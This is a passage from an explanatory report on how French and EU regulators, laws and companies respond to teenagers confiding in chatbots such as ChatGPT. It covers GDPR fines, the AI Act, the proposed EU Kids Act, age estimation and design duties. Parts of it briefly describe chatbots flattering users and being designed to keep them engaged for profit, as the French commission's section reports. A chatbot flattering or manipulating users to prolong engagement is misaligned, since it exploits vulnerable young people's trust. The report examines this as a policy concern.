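The same Italian authority fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) lists the reasons: no adequate legal basis for training ChatGPT, too little information for users, failure to report a data breach properly and no age checks to protect minors. The authority also ordered OpenAI to run a six-month public information campaign. But the Tribunale di Roma (2026), Rome's civil court, annulled the whole decision in March 2026, having suspended it a year earlier.

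The court decided only that the Italian authority no longer had the power to act, and never examined whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026). When a company has its main European base in one EU country, that country's authority normally leads cross-border cases. OpenAI's Irish subsidiary became its main European base in February 2024, nine months before the fine, so the court held that the case belonged to Ireland.

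The legal scholars Christakis and Monga (2026) argue in *Establish, Then Escape?* that this could leave nobody able to punish OpenAI for what it did when it launched ChatGPT. Ireland's authority has power over OpenAI because the company has a base there, but OpenAI had none at the time. By the same reasoning, a company under investigation in several countries could void all the pending fines by opening an office in another. The two scholars think the EU's Court of Justice may have to settle the question. In March, before the Italian court published its reasons, the Italian authority had not decided whether to appeal.

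The ruling also affects the CNIL, which received at least five complaints about ChatGPT after its launch. Young people in France can still complain to the CNIL, but Ireland's Data Protection Commission now leads oversight of how OpenAI handles their data. The CNIL therefore has limited power over ChatGPT, the best-known chatbot in the survey it commissioned.

Regulators have achieved more through pressure than through fines. Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT in 2023, and within weeks OpenAI had published a privacy notice, introduced an age check and let users opt out of having their chats used for training. That opt-out is still the most useful control for a teenager who doesn't want OpenAI to train on their messages.

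Ireland's Data Protection Commission has recently used the same approach for sensitive data. Its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools and AI model* (2026), published on 4 December, reports that several technology companies have promised not to train AI on special category data, which includes health data. Others have not yet done so, and talks continue. The regulator doesn't name the companies, and its main concern is AI agents that connect to people's email, private messages or health apps, so it is unclear whether the promises cover what a teenager types about panic attacks directly into a chatbot.

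### What does the CNIL advise?

In *Intelligence artificielle (IA)*, a page for the general public, the CNIL tells people to take certain precautions when they use AI. It also has guides on how to see the data an organisation holds about them, object to its use or have it erased, and a separate guide to the rights of minors. Anyone who gets no satisfactory answer from a company can complain to the CNIL online.

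For the teenager in Lyon, the right to object means turning off training in the settings, ideally before writing anything personal, because OpenAI may keep de-identified copies of chats it has already used. The right to erasure means deleting the chat, any memories based on it and any files saved separately. In its December statement, the Irish regulator encourages people to read companies' policies and learn how to opt out. This puts much of the work on users, but two thirds of young people in France say they don't know what happens to their information.

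## What have public bodies and companies done?

In early December 2026, neither France nor the EU had a law written specifically for teenagers who confide in general-purpose chatbots, although parts of the EU's AI Act apply to every chatbot. The European Commission has proposed stopping chatbots from acting as friends to minors. Companies have introduced age estimation, parental controls and limits on role-play, but there is little independent evidence of how well these work.

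### Which measures respond to the survey?

The clearest response is the Council of Europe session of 5 June 2026, where the CNIL and Groupe VYV presented their results. According to the Council of Europe, speakers said that chatbots and companion apps mostly operate without rules made for them. Several sets of rules may each cover part of what a chatbot does, but none covers enough. People from some specialised health apps said that such products reach the market without prior assessment or clear rules on liability.

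The speakers called for clearer labels on conversational agents, quicker regulation, and an ethical framework for chatbots that young people use or are likely to use. The phrase "likely to use" would extend the framework to ChatGPT, which OpenAI doesn't make specifically for teenagers. Nothing binding came out of the session, but the committee promised to keep consulting young people and others.

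The CNIL and Groupe VYV followed up the survey with their November booklet. Most other measures began before the survey results came out. The French government ordered an expert report on generative AI ten weeks before the results. The EU adopted the Digital Services Act in 2022 and the AI Act in 2024, and French senators passed a bill on children and screens in late 2025. The European Commission proposed a law on children's use of online services four months after the results, but there is no evidence that the survey prompted it.

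The European Parliament's research service published a report on young people's mental health in July 2026. *Mental health of Young people in a digital era* (2026), a summary on the French health website Pratiques en santé, lists eleven authors, nine of them from Ipsos. Ipsos BVA belongs to the Ipsos group, so those nine may have known about the survey, but that doesn't show that they used it.

### What did the French commission recommend?

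In February 2026 Anne Le Hénanff, the French minister for AI and digital affairs, asked an advisory council, the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique (CIANum), to set up a commission on the risks of generative AI. The commission's nine members, who included two professors of psychiatry, an AI researcher and two law professors, held 55 hearings. They gave President Emmanuel Macron their report, with 18 recommendations, on 10 November. The council's *Protéger sans empêcher* (roughly, "Protecting without preventing") presents the findings.

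The commission blames emotional attachment on chatbots' very human manner and their habit of flattering the user, and it considers the risk of dependence greatest with AI companions. Xinhua's *France : des experts recommandent de mieux encadrer l'IA générative* (2026) describes the remedy as strict limits on "excessive" flattery and human likeness from the design stage, so that companies can't exploit psychological weaknesses for profit. CNRS's *IA : tous vulnérables*, an interview with the co-chair Serena Villata, introduces the report as a call to remove all emotional bias from these systems. That is a much stronger demand, and it might rule out even a sympathetic word about a break-up, which the limits Xinhua describes would allow.

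Blick's *L'IA vous flatte pour monétiser votre cerveau, selon un psychiatre* (2026), an AFP story, reports that the commission wants a high level of protection for minors in any system they can use, with stronger filters and blocks on dangerous requests. This would cover ChatGPT as well as companion apps. To support its concern, the council claims that 92% of adolescents admit spending more time on these tools than they would like. That figure can hardly apply to all French teenagers, since only about 84% of 11-to-18-year-olds in the Ipsos BVA survey use AI at all.

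Social networks sell advertisers their users' attention. The commission expects AI companies to move on to an "economy of cognition". Vie publique's *IA générative : quelles vulnérabilités individuelles et collectives ?* describes this economy as centred on users' emotions and psychological profiles. Raphaël Gaillard, one of the two psychiatrists, told AFP that a chatbot's only intention is to keep people online.

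Gaillard's remark does not hold for every chatbot. A company that charges a flat monthly fee pays for the computing behind each extra conversation and earns nothing more from it. A company that sells advertising earns more the longer people stay, so the arrival of ads in ChatGPT is important. The commission, CIANum, is more careful in its report and treats the business models as still developing and advertising as a trend to watch.

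The commission wants independent evaluations of consumer AI systems before and after release. It also wants authorities and approved researchers to have access to data on how companies train their models, how people use them and how the companies make money from them. Outsiders could then check, for example, whether conversations about loneliness bring in more revenue than others. These are recommendations to the government, and none had become law by early December.

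### Does any French law cover chatbots?

France's main law on minors online in 2026 was about social media. On 21 July, senators adopted the *Proposition de loi visant à protéger les mineurs* (Sénat, 2026). Article 1 would have banned children under 15 from social networks, and the text never mentions chatbots. The ban would not have applied to ChatGPT, because a social network connects users with one another, while ChatGPT users write to a program. It would have kept children under 15 away from a chatbot inside Snapchat or Instagram, but only by banning them from the whole service.

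In *Amendement N° AC35*, Belluco, Gustave and other deputies proposed to stop social networks from offering minors personalised AI chatbots. The amendment lapsed, and it wouldn't have covered ChatGPT or a separate companion app anyway.

On 14 August the Constitutional Council, which checks that French laws comply with the constitution, struck down Article 1. The rest became law on 24 August, according to OpenCongress France's *Protéger les mineurs des risques auxquels les expose l'utilisation des réseaux sociaux*. The law extends the school mobile phone ban to upper secondary schools, among other things.

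The French government has not given up on banning social networks for under-15s. Macron submitted a new version of the ban to the EU on 14 September (Carbonnet, 2026, *Interdiction des réseaux sociaux aux moins de 15 ans*). It would let 13-to-15-year-olds use social networks with a parent's permission, according to Euractiv's *La France opte pour des restrictions moins strictes sur les réseaux sociaux*. Bador-Fritche's *Protection des mineurs en ligne* (2026) describes the government as still trying to revive the ban in December.

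The senators' own bill, by Catherine Morin-Desailly, is older. A Senate briefing on it describes AI companions as a new risk to children, with psychological effects that are still poorly assessed but have already had tragic consequences in several cases. The Senate adopted the bill, but the government didn't take it up.

### Which European rules reach a chatbot used as a confidant?

The AI Act's bans have applied since February 2025. Article 5 prohibits AI systems that manipulate people, or exploit weaknesses due to their age, in a way that distorts their behaviour and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The ban covers both general-purpose chatbots and companions, but the threshold is high. A chatbot designed to make a 13-year-old feel guilty for logging off might meet it if the child stopped sleeping. A chatbot that merely agrees too much probably wouldn't, because trials so far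 have found small average effects.

Since August 2026, companies have also had to make clear that people are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. This helps people who might mistake a chatbot for a person, but it does little for a teenager who becomes attached to one while knowing it's a machine.

The Act's strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. The EU has postponed most of these duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including some toys and medical devices. The delay makes little difference here, because a general-purpose chatbot doesn't become high-risk when a teenager confides in it. The high-risk list includes emotion recognition only when it uses biometric data such as a face or voice, so it doesn't cover inferring sadness from typed words.

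The Digital Services Act requires online platforms open to minors to protect their privacy and safety. The law defines a platform as a service that makes its users' content available to the public. A private conversation with ChatGPT doesn't fit that definition, but a companion service where users publish characters for others might fit it. Very large platforms and search engines must also assess risks to minors and to mental well-being. This duty covers a chatbot only to the extent that the European Commission classifies it, or its search function, as one of those services.

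If a company intends its app to diagnose or treat anxiety, the app is a medical device, and the company has to show that the app is safe and works. OpenAI doesn't sell ChatGPT as a treatment, so the same requirements don't apply when a teenager uses it as one. An app that promises only "well-being" can also fall outside these rules, which helps explain the complaint at the Council of Europe about products with no prior assessment.

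The proposed EU Kids Act, which the Commission presented in September 2026, would go furthest. It covers AI chatbots as well as social networks, games and app stores. Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux* reports that companies would have to prove that their services are safe by design. The commissioner Henna Virkkunen said that chatbots and AI assistants could no longer act as "human friends" to minors, which should reduce the risk of emotional dependence. Because assistants are included, a company couldn't avoid the rule by calling its product a general-purpose tool. The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the law, and may change it.

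| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | General-purpose chatbot used as a confidant | AI companion | Health tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act: ban on harmful manipulation | Applies since February 2025 | Yes, but only for significant harm | Yes, same limit | Yes, same limit |
| AI Act: telling users it is an AI | Applies since August 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI Act: high-risk duties | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | No | Not in general | Some medical devices |
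| Digital Services Act: protection of minors | Applies since February 2024 | Mostly no | If users publish content on it | Rarely |
| Medical device rules | Apply | No | No | If sold to diagnose or treat |
| EU Kids Act | Proposed | Yes | Yes | Depends on the final text |
| French limit on social media | Struck down, new draft sent to the EU | No | Only inside a social network | No |

The GDPR applies to all three kinds of product, whatever a company calls them, but it governs what companies do with users' conversations, not how the chatbots behave.

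### What do companies do for minors?

OpenAI estimates users' ages to decide which version of ChatGPT they get. If the software classifies someone as a minor, ChatGPT limits sexual, romantic and violent role-play and graphic content. An adult mistaken for a minor can prove their age to get the normal version back. Parents who link their account to their child's can set hours when ChatGPT is off limits and turn off its voice mode or memory. In a crisis, ChatGPT is supposed to suggest a helpline, and OpenAI may alert a linked parent.

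Google lets parents manage a younger child's access to Gemini through its Family Link app. In November 2025, Character.AI closed open-ended chats with its characters to users under 18. Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters in early 2026 but left its general assistant open to them.

The strictest of these restrictions apply to invented characters. A 16-year-old who can no longer talk to one can still tell a general assistant about a break-up, a use much closer to what the survey measured. Limits on romantic role-play might affect the minority of personal users who sometimes see AI as a lover, but they have no obvious effect on the much larger group who see it as a life adviser.

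*Chatbots, jouets connectés* (Loupia, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were due to commit to a charter at the Paris Peace Forum on 10 November. In an interview published around the same time, Macron said France must ban any uses of AI that put children at risk.

Independent researchers have mostly tested chatbots' answers and have done much less to test whether the controls around them work. Peart and colleagues found that chatbots performed poorly in long conversations, which raises concerns about crisis referral because a chatbot can't refer someone to a helpline if it hasn't detected a problem.

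Age estimation is harder to judge from outside, because only the company knows which accounts it has flagged. No independent measurement of OpenAI's system appears to be public. Such a test would need to report errors for minors and adults separately, because a single accuracy figure would hide the trade-off between them. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 accounts, 200 belong to minors, and the software correctly classifies 90% of minors and 90% of adults. It finds 180 minors and misses 20, who get the adult version. It also flags 80 adults, who make up nearly a third of the 260 flagged accounts. The company can miss fewer minors by flagging accounts more readily, but then more adults have to prove their age.

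Parental controls only work in families that use them. They are also least likely to help children who have no account of their own or whose problems come from their parents.

### Should there be an age limit?

A minimum age is easy to explain, would protect children before they form a habit, and doesn't require anyone to decide which conversations are harmful. Companies' own age rules aren't enough, since many 11- and 12-year-olds already ask AI for personal advice.

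France's Constitutional Council struck down a social media ban intended to protect minors, according to Xinhua's *Le Conseil constitutionnel français censure l'interdiction des réseaux sociaux* (2026). The judges accepted that aim as legitimate but found the ban too general, because it did not distinguish between services by function, content or risk and ignored each child's situation. They therefore found that it restricted freedom of expression more than necessary. It would also have forced all users, including adults, to prove their age without enough privacy safeguards.

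A general ban on chatbots for under-15s would face the same problems, perhaps more severely, because young people also use chatbots for homework. The Conseil de l'IA et du numérique's *Protection des mineurs en ligne par le contrôle de l'âge* reports further objections from critics, who say that a ban only delays a sudden, unprepared entry into the digital world, that children can get around age checks with a VPN (software that hides their location), and that the checks may shut out vulnerable minors.

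Supporters can reply that a narrower rule would avoid much of this. It could apply only to companion chatbots, or to features such as romantic role-play, and still allow homework use. A limit can also be useful without stopping every child. France's new social media draft is narrower in another way, since it allows access from 13 with a parent's permission. For chatbots, though, requiring permission would put off some of the young people who most want privacy.

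The survey also suggests that an under-15 age limit would affect little of this use. If the French sample has equal numbers at each age, about 100 of the personal users are under 15, or roughly one in five. Under-15s make up about 13% of the respondents who screen positive for anxiety, so whatever the limit did for children, it would not apply to most of the anxious young people in the survey.

### Should companies have to change how chatbots behave?

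Design duties would protect a 19-year-old as well as a 13-year-old, if lawmakers apply them to all users. The French commission favours these duties because it thinks the burden of protection shouldn't fall on users or the people around them. Bador-Fritche reports that in December the Senate's European affairs committee also adopted a draft resolution asking platforms to take responsibility from the design stage, in preference to a single age threshold. Hayes makes a similar case in *Concevoir des agents conversationnels d'IA plus sûrs*, a paper for the Canadian AI institute Mila, arguing that existing digital rules are poorly suited to systems that imitate human conversation well enough to influence trust, behaviour and attachment.

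Lawmakers would have trouble defining when a chatbot's warmth becomes "excessive" flattery, and a poorly written rule could remove the feeling of being heard without judgement, which many daily users value. If ChatGPT answered them coldly and formally, some might stop asking for help, and others might move to a product with fewer safeguards that regulators can't easily reach.

In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, friendlier versions of a chatbot increased attachment without seeming more helpful. It therefore seems possible, at least for adults, to remove claims of feelings and hints of a relationship without making the advice less useful. A rule against specific behaviour, such as telling a minor "I love you", would also be easier to enforce than a ban on excess.

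Evaluation before release is easier to require by law, but its value depends on the test. A model might pass a test that uses one alarming message and still miss signs that build up over a long conversation. Companies also change their models often, so one test at launch would soon be out of date. Evaluation after release, which the commission calls for, would address the second problem if someone paid for it.

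### Lessons, or more people to talk to?

Few people oppose education about AI. The French commission wants large-scale AI training from an early age, and schools and families already have some material. *Grandir dans un monde connecté, ça s'apprend*, a guide from CLEMI, the French body for media education, has a chapter for parents on AI companions and teenagers' relationships. The CNIL's *IA et éducation* presents a resolution that data protection authorities from around the world adopted in November, after work by a group that the CNIL chairs. Its eleven principles deal with AI in the education sector, so they have little bearing on what teenagers tell chatbots such as ChatGPT in private.

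The case against relying on lessons is that knowing about a risk may not change behaviour, especially if people prefer a chatbot that agrees with them. Companies may also use lessons as an excuse to leave the product as it is.

However, some of the problems in the survey come from a lack of knowledge. Some personal users think AI is never wrong, and most don't claim to know what happens to the information they give it. Teachers can correct the first belief in an afternoon by showing pupils a few mistakes that a chatbot stated confidently. They can also show pupils how to opt out of having their chats used to train AI. Schools can start now, while the EU Kids Act may take years.

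More human care has the best evidence of any remedy, though that evidence concerns mental health in general rather than chatbots. According to a summary by Pratiques en santé, the European Parliament's research service set out six options for the EU in its July report. They include mental health promotion in schools, early help at drop-in "youth places", a quality framework for digital mental health tools, and better enforcement of digital law for children. The quality framework would cover health apps but not ChatGPT. The research service listed AI companions that simulate empathy as one of three digital risks, but found that digital use overall has a moderate effect on mental health, smaller than that of sleep or bullying.

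The evidence is strongest for schools and youth places. The report estimates that the two together could reduce the number of young people with mental disorders by 5 to 10% and save €84 billion to €168 billion. Those savings are 5% and 10% of €1.68 trillion, the estimated cost of doing nothing from 2024 to 2033. They are only as reliable as that total, which the researchers put between €1.28 trillion and €2.02 trillion.

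Even with enough money, it might be hard to find staff, since French public hospitals already have many vacant posts for psychiatrists. More therapists also wouldn't match a chatbot's constant availability, for example when someone wants to complain about a friend at midnight. Personal users give that availability as their reason for using chatbots more often than any other.

But care can be worth paying for even if it doesn't replace those conversations. The cost of a psychologist matters more to anxious personal users than to the others, and nearly half of Europeans aged 15 to 24 report needs that the health system doesn't meet. Youth places are meant to help people before they need a psychiatrist. Better chatbots could make the shortage more pressing. In the Mexican trial, women with access to the therapy app became more likely to see a therapist, which helps only if a therapist has time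 to see them.
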